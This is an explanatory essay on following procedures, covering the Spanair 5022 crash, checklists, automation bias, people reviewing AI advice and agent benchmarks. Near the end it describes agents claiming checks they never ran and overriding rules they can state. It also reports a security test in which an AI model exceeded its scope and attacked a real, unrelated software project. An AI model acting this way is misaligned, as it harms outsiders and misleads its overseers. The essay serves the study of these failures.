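Risking one's own life and holding a licence are clearly not enough to ensure adherence, but they may still help. Nobody in these studies removed either while keeping the rest of the job the same. Comparing airline pilots with people who fly large drones from the ground would come close to isolating the effect of risking one's life, since their tasks are similar but only the pilots would die in a crash.

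Whether a regulator's power to ground an operation improves adherence is also largely untested. Mechanics and pilots answer to the same regulator, so this power cannot explain a difference between them, but both groups might follow procedures less closely without it. England's infection targets suggest that outside pressure can work, but the American nuclear plants that responded to such pressure in a rule-bound way suggest that it often doesn't.

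There is also no good test of whether line speed affects adherence. The two American nuclear plants show that people can follow procedures under severe time pressure if help is nearby, but a repair crew can wait ten minutes for an engineer more easily than workers on a moving assembly line can. A proper test would slow a line and change nothing else. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production after the door plug accident might have provided one, but Boeing made too many other changes in the same period.

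## Warnings, interlocks and electronic checklists

An interlock is a device that physically or electronically prevents an action until a condition is met. For example, a switch in a microwave oven's door stops the oven when someone opens it. An interlock works equally well for careful and careless people, so it avoids most of the problems that make people depart from procedures. However, somebody has to design it properly and notice if it stops working, as the faulty interlock on the Gulfstream at Bedford showed.

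Safety specialists rank precautions in a "hierarchy of controls". The best is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to substitute something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as guards, interlocks and relief valves, come third, followed by administrative controls, such as procedures, permits and training, and finally protective equipment, such as gloves. Physical safeguards rank above written rules because they don't rely on a tired worker remembering something. Warnings are harder to place because engineers build them into the machine, but they help only if a person hears them, understands them and acts.

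Manufacturers use the Japanese term *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, for simple devices that prevent or reveal errors. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who worked with Toyota, described a factory where workers sometimes left one of two small springs out of a switch. He had them put two springs in a dish before they started each switch. If a spring was left in the dish, the worker knew that the switch was incomplete. A plug that fits only one way round gives stronger protection because it prevents the mistake instead of just revealing it. Both kinds of device guard only against mistakes that someone has foreseen.

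### The take-off configuration warning

Most airliners have a warning that sounds if the pilots begin a take-off with the flaps or certain other controls set wrongly. CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the official Spanish report on the crash of Spanair Flight 5022, describes this system on that type of jet. When the pilots pushed both throttles forward on the ground, a horn and a synthetic voice alerted them if the flaps or slats were not in a take-off position.

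Pilots often push the throttles forward in flight with the flaps retracted, so the warning has to be disabled in the air. Switches on the nose landing gear detect whether the aircraft's weight is compressing it. They control relays (electrically operated switches) that enable the warning when the aircraft is on the ground.

The take-off warning has saved many crews from their own mistakes. In NASA's confidential reports from 1988 to 2009, investigators found 88 cases of the warning sounding because of an incorrect flap setting. When the FAA certified aircraft, however, it treated the warning as a backup for the crew and classed it as "non-essential". Manufacturers therefore did not have to ensure that it would keep working after a single fault, or that the pilots would know if it failed. CIAIAC reasonably calls this inconsistent with the rule that airlines could not dispatch an MD-82 if they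 knew the warning was broken.

### Spanair 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people on board was due to fly from Madrid to Gran Canaria. The crew set the flaps to 11 degrees, taxied to the runway and received permission to take off. They then noticed that the probe measuring the outside air temperature was overheating, with a reading that reached 104°C. The probe has a heater that keeps ice off it in flight but should be off on the ground. The crew returned to parking.

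Technicians confirmed that the heater was on. The airline's list of equipment that could be out of service allowed the aircraft to leave without probe heating if no icing was forecast. The technicians pulled a circuit breaker to cut the heater's power, which stopped the probe from heating but did not reveal why it had been hot.

The pilots were more than an hour late when they restarted the engines. The captain had remarked on the delay and was answering some checklist items before the first officer read them. The first officer kept coming back to whether the automatic throttle would work. A third person in the cockpit joined in conversations unrelated to the flight.

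The flaps were now retracted, and the pilots missed four chances to correct this:

- After engine start, the first officer should have moved the flap lever. Spanair first officers usually waited for the captain to ask, and this captain did not.
- The flaps were the ninth and last item on the after-start checklist. After the eighth, the captain interrupted to have the first officer request permission to taxi.
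- The taxi checklist ended with a briefing that should have covered the flaps. The crew did not give it.
- As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer recited the final items, including "eleven" for the flaps. The instruments almost certainly showed zero. The captain was steering and could not check the answer.

Northwest had removed its last flap check before the Detroit crash. Spanair still had one, but it failed because the first officer gave the answer he expected without really looking. A green light for the reserve-thrust system should also have been off because the slats were retracted, but neither pilot seems to have noticed.

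The configuration warning never sounded. The stall warning began as the aircraft left the ground. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice repeating "stall". The aircraft rose to only 40 feet and hit the ground about ten seconds after becoming airborne. The crash killed 154 people and seriously injured the other 18.

The crew might still have saved the aircraft by moving the flap lever. CIAIAC calculates that partly extending the slats would have lowered the stall speed by 30 knots. In 2005, a Boeing 737 crew took off from Washington with the flaps up and no warning, but the first officer noticed at about 100 feet, extended the flaps and recovered. The Spanair pilots had regularly practised engine failures, but their airline's training did not include this kind of stall. The lack of a warning may also have misled them by giving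 them another reason to believe the flaps were set.

CIAIAC attributes the accident to the crew losing control after they failed to set the flaps and slats, and lists the silent warning and poor crew resource management as contributing factors. COPAC, the Spanish pilots' professional college, argues in *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that the official report did not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation.

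### Why the warning was silent

The hot probe may have been a sign that the warning was broken. A single relay, R2-5, turned the probe heater off and enabled the warning when the aircraft was on the ground. If the whole relay had stuck in its "air" position, the heater would have stayed on and the warning would have stayed silent.

Airlines' experience makes this plausible. Between 2000 and 2008, Boeing received 103 reports of abnormal probe temperatures, and mechanics fixed 71 of them by replacing only this relay. Boeing also knew of 13 failed warning tests that mechanics had fixed in the same way. In July 2009, another Spanair crew saw that a probe was hot, remembered the accident, tested their warning and found that it did not work.

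The recovered relay does not prove the theory, however. Its heater contacts had fused together at some point and later separated, which would explain the hot probe. But when investigators clamped the heater contacts together, the warning contacts still worked normally. Evidence from other systems also suggested that the relay had power. The crash had destroyed much of the wiring and badly damaged the throttle switches, so investigators could not rule out a fault in either. They never established why the warning failed.

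A test before the flight might have revealed the fault. After the Detroit crash in 1987, the manufacturer advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day, and this crew had already flown that one, from Barcelona, in the morning. Spanair's checklists came from its owner, SAS, which had received the advice but not adopted it. Three of the five other European airlines that CIAIAC examined tested the warning before every flight. European regulators made that test compulsory two months after the Spanair accident.

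An incident at another airline had also shown the danger the year before. An MD-83 took off from Lanzarote without flaps, rolled as far as about 60 degrees to each side, and recovered. CIAIAC's separate investigation found that a circuit breaker had been open since maintenance in Madrid the previous night, which put the takeoff warning in flight mode and kept it from sounding on the ground. A fault like this does no harm until a crew forgets the flaps, and there may be no sign of it in the cockpit before then.

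### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose pilots forget the flaps on one flight in 1,000, their checklist misses one such omission in ten, and the warning fails one time in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real airline. If the three failures are independent, the chance of all of them happening on the same flight is:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Without the warning, a crew would take off without flaps once in 10,000 flights. The warning makes this 1,000 times less likely.

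But failures often share a cause. Suppose an interruption affects 1 per cent of flights. On those flights, crews forget the flaps 5 per cent of the time and the checklist misses half the omissions. On other flights, crews forget the flaps once in 2,000 times and the checklist still misses one omission in ten. Overall, crews still forget about once in 1,000 flights, but all the safeguards fail together about once in 3.3 million flights, three times as often as before.

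Disaster is far more likely if the fault that silences the warning also causes the interruption. Suppose the warning still fails on one flight in 1,000, but only on interrupted flights. The chance of disaster is then 1/1,000 × 5/100 × 1/2, or one in 40,000. That is 250 times the original figure, although each safeguard fails about as often as before. The Spanair crash may have been such a case, if the relay caused both the hot probe and the silent warning.

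People may also check less carefully because they trust the warning. If they miss half the omissions instead of a tenth, and their failures are otherwise independent of the warning's, the risk of an omission going undetected rises fivefold.

| Assumption | Take-offs without flaps or a warning |
|---|---|
| No warning system | 1 in 10,000 flights |
| Warning system, independent failures | 1 in 10 million |
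| Interruptions affect both the crew and their checks | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Crews relax and miss half the omissions | 1 in 2 million |
| Warning fails only on interrupted flights | 1 in 40,000 |

A reliable warning is much better than none, even if crews become less careful because they have it. They would lose the whole benefit only if the warning were very unreliable. For example, if crews missed half the omissions and the warning failed one time in five, the risk would be one in 10,000, the same as without a warning. Testing the warning regularly is therefore at least as important as telling pilots not to depend on it.

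### How an electronic checklist works

An electronic checklist can combine the crew's check with an automatic one. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, describes the version on the Boeing 777. A box on the screen marks the current item, so an interrupted pilot can find the place again. For a "sensed" item, such as the flaps, the system checks the actual position and turns the line green only when the position is correct. The system cannot sense whether the pilots have held a proper briefing, so they have to confirm that themselves.

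The screen does not show "checklist complete" until every item is complete, and it always shows the next normal checklist in sequence. At Detroit, the first officer read the before-take-off items although the crew had skipped the taxi checklist. On a 777, the taxi checklist would still have been on the screen, with the flaps item incomplete. With the same system at Madrid, reciting "eleven" would not have turned the flaps line green. But of the 15 paper-checklist errors that Boorman lists, never opening the checklist is the only one the 777 system neither prevents nor reduces.

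To estimate the benefit of electronic checklists, two Boeing employees analysed 81 accidents since 1978 on jets with two-pilot cockpits. For each accident, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results for all 81 accidents.

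The 777's electronic checklist would have prevented an estimated 15.2 accidents. A simpler version, without sensed items or links to the aircraft's fault messages, would have prevented 8.3, so these two features account for nearly half of the estimated benefit. A hypothetical version that alerted pilots to an unfinished checklist before take-off or landing would have prevented 19.5.

Boorman acknowledges that the analysts were not impartial. One trained pilots to use the system and the other was an expert in its design. The method also counted only accidents that the new checklist might have prevented, not any that it might have caused. By 2001, airlines were flying 320 Boeing 777s with the checklist. Boorman reports that it consistently prevented errors but gives no error rate from those flights.

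More recent work has tried to automate emergency checklists further. In an experiment with 12 commercial pilots, *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* compared a new design with a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. With the new design, pilots finished 31.3 per cent faster after an electrical failure and 42.0 per cent faster after a hydraulic one. Saving time is valuable in an emergency, but pilots who finish a checklist faster do not necessarily complete it more accurately.

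### When crews rely on the automatic check

NASA researchers were already worried about overreliance before the 777 entered service. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) had 12 airline crews each fly a trip of four short flights in a simulator to compare a paper checklist with two electronic ones that sensed completed items. One electronic checklist still required pilots to acknowledge each item, while the other marked items complete automatically. The researchers found evidence of a possible drawback to automating the whole check.

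*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined how crews decided whether to shut down an engine. More automated checklists seemed to discourage crews from gathering information for themselves. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist wrongly shut down an engine, compared with a quarter of those using paper. The study had only 12 crews, so if they were split evenly between the three checklists, the difference is between three crews out of four and one out of four.

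Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error this causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system does not report it. In a commission error, a person acts on an automated cue that is wrong. They tested for both by having pilots of highly automated airliners fly simulated flights.

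Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulator trials between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which the display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They did not use this other evidence properly, though their haste is understandable because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous.

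In later experiments with students and professional pilots, automation bias persisted in two-person crews, even with improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. Training that focused on automation bias itself did reduce omission errors among the students.

Automation can also change how two pilots follow each other's work. In *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, Segal (1994) used the earlier NASA simulator trial to study this and found that the cockpit's design affected how pilots interacted. Pilots learn a lot from watching a colleague's hands. In one incident Segal quotes, a first officer began an emergency descent without a word, and the captain could see exactly what he was doing. If a new checklist moves that work to a screen, designers need to make sure the other pilot can still follow it.

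### Digital procedures in factories

Factories can build the same kind of sensing into digital work instructions. A screen shows the next step, a scanner confirms the worker has picked up the right part, and an electronic wrench measures how tight each bolt is. The system can hold back the next step until the wrench has recorded the right number of bolts at the right tightness. A box the worker ticks is much weaker protection, because it records only the worker's claim to have done the step.

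Headsets that overlay each instruction on the work have shown promise in the laboratory. In a 2003 experiment, Arthur Tang and colleagues compared one with printed and on-screen instructions and found that the overlay reduced assembly errors by 82 per cent. But the participants were building models from toy blocks, and a factory worker who has done the same job for years may gain much less.

As of 2026, it is still hard to say how much digital instructions reduce errors in ordinary production. A company that introduces them often rewrites its procedures and retrains its workers at the same time, so a fall in defects may have several causes. The system's own records can also be misleading, because they include only the errors it can detect.

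## People checking the advice of AI systems

Suppose an AI system examines photographs of the inside of a jet engine and recommends leaving the engine in service. An inspector then has to look at the evidence, accept or override the recommendation, and record the decision. This procedure is much like challenge and response, and each step can become a formality.

The inspector may read the recommendation first and then glance at the photographs to confirm it. If the software highlights certain areas, the inspector may look only there. Accepting may take one click while overriding requires a written explanation, so agreeing is easier at the end of a long shift. The record will show that a named person reviewed the recommendation, but "accepted", like "checked" on a cockpit checklist, shows little about what that person looked at.

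People sometimes accept advice they distrust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones.

### Evidence that the AI selects

Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what happens when doctors have to inspect the evidence for an AI system's answers (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI system's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each source supported that answer, they could revise their own.

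The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

Their trust in the citations was reasonable. When most of the doctors rating a question thought a citation supported the AI's answer, that answer was correct 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. But the AI system had also chosen the sources, so a doctor who reads only those can check whether they support the answer but may miss a guideline that contradicts it.

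The groups of 23 and 25 are small, and the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. Every doctor had to rate the citations, so the experiment cannot show whether requiring this check was better than letting them read as they pleased.

### How many errors come from the advice?

A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI system may not have copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose illnesses the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 62.3 per cent of consultations without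 the AI's help and 74.6 per cent with it.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. The advice therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. The comparison also makes the AI's benefit look somewhat larger, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

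Doctors trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of such training, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Patel, a newsletter writer, puts the gap at 14 percentage points. Part of that gap may exist because good advice raised scores, since the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT. It also had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

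### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much accuracy can fall without this safeguard. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

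People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI system's advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate across an important 25 per cent threshold. These changes corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced a new one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the new mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

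Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4 to compare seeing the AI's opinion before judging a case with seeing it afterwards. On difficult cases, doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who judged first scored 82 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

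The software's design may have disadvantaged the judge-first group, whose doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system prompted the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's views, but this did not work reliably. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. A better design would generate and save the AI's answer before giving the model the doctor's. A similar problem arises when two pilots check the same switch and one answers before the other has looked.

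When doctors judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it provides little evidence of how well doctors catch errors, whether they judge the case before or after seeing the AI's opinion.

### When a reviewer adds errors

In the same trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Human review can therefore make results worse, because people override good advice as well as bad.

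Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones removes 30 errors. If the same reviewer also replaces 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations with wrong answers, that adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 68. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. In this example f has to be below about 3.2 per cent. If the AI improves until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, f has to be below about 0.6 per cent. As the AI gets better, the reviewer needs to be more selective about overriding it. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who prevents one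 death may be worth having despite adding several trivial mistakes.

Radiologists seem to have undervalued good advice from an AI in a study that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard presented at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. On one standard measure, the AI outperformed 78 per cent of the 227 radiologists, but seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical of AI advice could do harm.

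The choice of denominator can also make review look safer than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve assessments met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2 per cent of all assessments, but 10 per cent of the 120 in which the AI was wrong.

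### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

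These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation to delay them, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarises. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for high-risk AI in already regulated products follow in 2028.

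Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could see the evidence and were free to reject the advice, but they still abandoned many correct answers. A company must measure its oversight to know whether it is effective.

### AI in cockpits and hangars

For aircraft, the Act works mainly through aviation law. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of regulators in September that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants people to have a realistic role in normal and abnormal conditions, with suitable training, alerts and ways to take over.

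EASA sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to decisions, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had not yet responded to comments as of September, and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual parts of aviation. In June EASA also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3.

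Developers are already demonstrating such systems. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty while leaving the decision to the pilot.

EASA proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations, which could include repair firms, may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is sensible if the verification is real. For example, a mechanic can independently check a crack flagged by an AI system by measuring it, but not just by reading the system's explanation.

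The US regulator, the FAA, is at an earlier stage, and its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, designers must specify which responsibilities belong to people and which to systems. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use and could come to differ from the version the FAA approved.

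Traditional certification relies on designers being able to explain every part of a system, which they cannot do for most machine learning. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence.

### Cameras that watch for missed steps

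AI can also check people's work. Researchers have built systems that analyze video of someone following a procedure and identify steps the person missed, added, altered or did out of order. *MistExit* (2026) notes that most of these systems need the whole video before they can find a mistake. That may be soon enough to catch a missing bolt while the aircraft is still in the factory, but it is too late to stop a worker from opening the wrong pipe.

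Newer systems detect mistakes while the task is under way. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) compares several on two example videos, one of someone making tea and one of someone making pinwheels, a rolled snack. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mistakes found. The best method scored 88.3 on tea and 78.6 on pinwheels, while two earlier methods scored between 9.5 and 55.1. This is a large improvement, but two kitchen videos cannot show how well the method would work in a factory.

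*PROVIA* (2026) includes industrial assembly among its tests and lets users limit the rate of false alarms. At 0.1 false alarms per minute, it found more mistakes than the rival systems on a set of cooking videos. That rate amounts to 48 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who has to check every AI alarm may start dismissing them without looking.

Designers also have to choose carefully what the camera counts. The review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) describes a measure of loose assembly that subtracts the number of times a worker tightens a bolt from the number of times the worker places a component. If a worker places four parts and tightens three bolts, the result is one, which indicates a problem. If a worker closes a door plug without fitting any bolts, and the camera does not count the plug as a placed component, the result is zero, so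 the measure misses the error. A system at Renton would also have needed to recognise that someone had opened the plug, because nobody had created a removal record.

### Applying the cockpit's lessons

The most useful practice to borrow from aviation is checking the evidence independently. The engine inspector could examine the unmarked photographs and write down the size of any damage before seeing the software's recommendation. This takes time, so an organisation should reserve it for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious. Rajpurkar suggests a different way to save effort: let the AI handle the cases where it is confident, give doctors the rest, and show doctors the AI's advice only when they are unsure. But the hospital would then miss the AI's confident mistakes unless it also checked a sample of the cases the AI handled alone.

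Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. First officers correct captains less often than captains correct them, and a junior inspector may be just as reluctant to overrule a system that is usually right and that managers bought to speed up the work. Requiring a long explanation for overriding the system, but none for accepting its advice, discourages challenges even if the organisation says it wants them.

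Feedback is harder to provide, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may never hear about the result. Reviewers who do hear about it may still not learn from it. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions. An explicit warning may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced the bias that people picked up from a faulty system, although the participants were 175 students doing an invented medical task.

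Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into some baggage scans and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. An organisation could similarly insert known errors into AI recommendations, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them. Reviewers would find out what they had missed, and managers would learn what share of errors the review catches. The organisation should also insert recommendations known to be correct, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

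## AI agents that must follow written procedures

When an AI system recommends leaving an engine in service, a person still has to act on the advice. An AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can act on its own. An agent connected to an airline's booking system can cancel a ticket or issue a refund within seconds, perhaps without anyone reviewing the case afterwards.

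An agent's adherence to procedures is much easier to study than a mechanic's, because the software around the agent logs every action and researchers can run the same task hundreds of times.

### What the agent receives

An agent usually receives its procedure as text, along with a list of tools. *Cortex* (2026) describes a simulated customer-service desk where the agent gets the company's policy, a description of each tool and the conversation so far, including the result of every tool it has used. To change a booking, the model writes the name of a tool and the details of the change. Ordinary software then makes the change and returns the result.

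The whole policy stays in the agent's context throughout the task, whereas pilots fly without most of their manual. An agent therefore has less need to remember the rules, but it can still give too little weight to one line of a long policy. The policy text also can't block an action by itself. If the policy forbids refunds on cheap tickets but the refund tool accepts any ticket, only the agent's adherence to the policy prevents the refund.

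Some agents also store memories of what a user has wanted in the past. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines conflicts between these memories and a stored procedure when nothing establishes which should take priority. Such cases have no correct answer to score, so the paper measures which one the agent tends to follow. Most tests of adherence avoid the problem by treating the written policy as final.

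### The tau-bench tests

The best-known of these tests is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released in 2024. It simulates an airline and an online shop. A second AI model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following the company's policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database matches the correct final state.

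A newer version, tau2-bench, adds a telephone company. The customer performs some of the steps there, so the agent has to talk the customer through them. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to make a change correctly and others require it to refuse. An agent that grants every request will fail the second kind.

The tests also measure consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times out of k, averaged over all the tasks. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at every task has a 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent, chance of succeeding eight times running. A second agent that always succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest has the same average on single attempts, but its score over eight attempts is still 90 per cent. Unlike the first agent's scattered errors, the second agent's failures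 come from a fixed fault that somebody could find and correct.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 per cent on all of eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

Those scores are now out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model passed 99.3 per cent of tau2-bench's telephone tasks and 91.9 per cent of its shop tasks, and the company has since released stronger models. The telephone tasks are now too easy to distinguish between good agents.

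Scores are difficult to compare over time because the tests have changed too. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release with more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks, so some agents must have lost marks earlier because of faults in the test. *MAD-OPD* counts a task as a success if the final database exactly matches the expected one, while *PolicyGuide* also requires certain statements about the conversation to be true. *Cortex* has a setting that replaces the basic policy instruction with a longer one written for a particular model. Two papers that report tau2-bench scores may therefore have measured slightly different things.

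An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists policy violations as one of the typical failures, alongside giving wrong information, leaving a transaction unfinished and misunderstanding what the customer wants.

### Tests built on operating procedures

Two other tests, the similarly named SOPBench and SOP-Bench, come closer to the procedures that people use at work. *SOPBench* (2025) argues that most tests of agents measure whether they finish the task but not whether they follow the required routine. It turns each procedure into a program of steps and conditions. The agent gets a description in ordinary language and has to carry out the right steps, and the program serves as the answer key. An early version had 663 tasks in five fields, while tau-bench had 165 in two.

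When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, and several other leading models passed between 30 and 50 per cent of the tasks. Users could also easily talk the agents into ignoring the procedures, which a test with only cooperative customers would not reveal.

For *SOP-Bench* (2025), human experts wrote procedures based on real industrial ones. An AI model then revised them for consistency and completeness, and the experts checked its changes. In the first results, from June 2025, two common agent designs completed an average of 27 and 48 per cent of the tasks. Developers have since replaced the models behind these scores several times.

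The revision makes the test fairer, since an agent cannot be expected to follow a procedure that contradicts itself. But it also removes much of what makes real procedures hard to follow. The refinery workers who waited months for a correction had inconsistent or incomplete documents. The experts deliberately added some complexity back, but planned complexity is different from unnoticed mistakes. A high score on SOP-Bench would show that an agent can follow a good procedure, but not how it would handle a flawed one.

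### Four kinds of failure

Agents depart from procedures in at least four ways, which call for different evidence.

| Failure | Example at an airline's service desk | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A step skipped or done out of order | The agent changes a booking and then asks whether the customer agrees to the price | Look at the order of events in the log |
| A precondition not checked | The agent cancels a ticket without looking up whether the fare allows it | Look for the missing enquiry before the action |
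| A check reported but not done | The agent tells the customer that it has confirmed the fare rules, but it never looked them up | Compare what the agent wrote with the tools it used |
| A rule known and overridden | The agent correctly states that the policy forbids a refund, then issues one | Compare the agent's answers about the rule with its actions |

Checking the final state of the database reveals only some procedural violations. The airline policy in tau-bench tells agents to list the details of a change and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it. If an agent skips this step and the customer would have agreed anyway, the database still ends up correct. An agent that cancels a ticket without checking the fare will also pass if the ticket happens to be refundable. The business jet pilots who left out the control check likewise landed safely on nearly every flight. *PolicyGuide*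 mentions a 2026 method called Near-Miss, by Rabinovich and colleagues, that audits agents' failures afterwards.

Checks that an agent reports but didn't do are the easiest failures to catch, provided someone reads the log. An agent cannot look up a fare without using a tool, so if it claims to have checked a fare and the log shows no lookup, the claim is false. In a cockpit, an observer has to guess from the angle of a pilot's head whether a pilot who said "checked" had looked. It is harder to catch an agent that retrieves the right record but misreads it, because the log shows the same lookup as it would for a correct check.

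### A model that called the action harmful

The clearest recent example of the fourth failure comes from a July 2026 security test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm but was still a serious incident.

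The institute then investigated why it had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers recreated the test in simulation, watched what the model did, and asked it about the limits of the task. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

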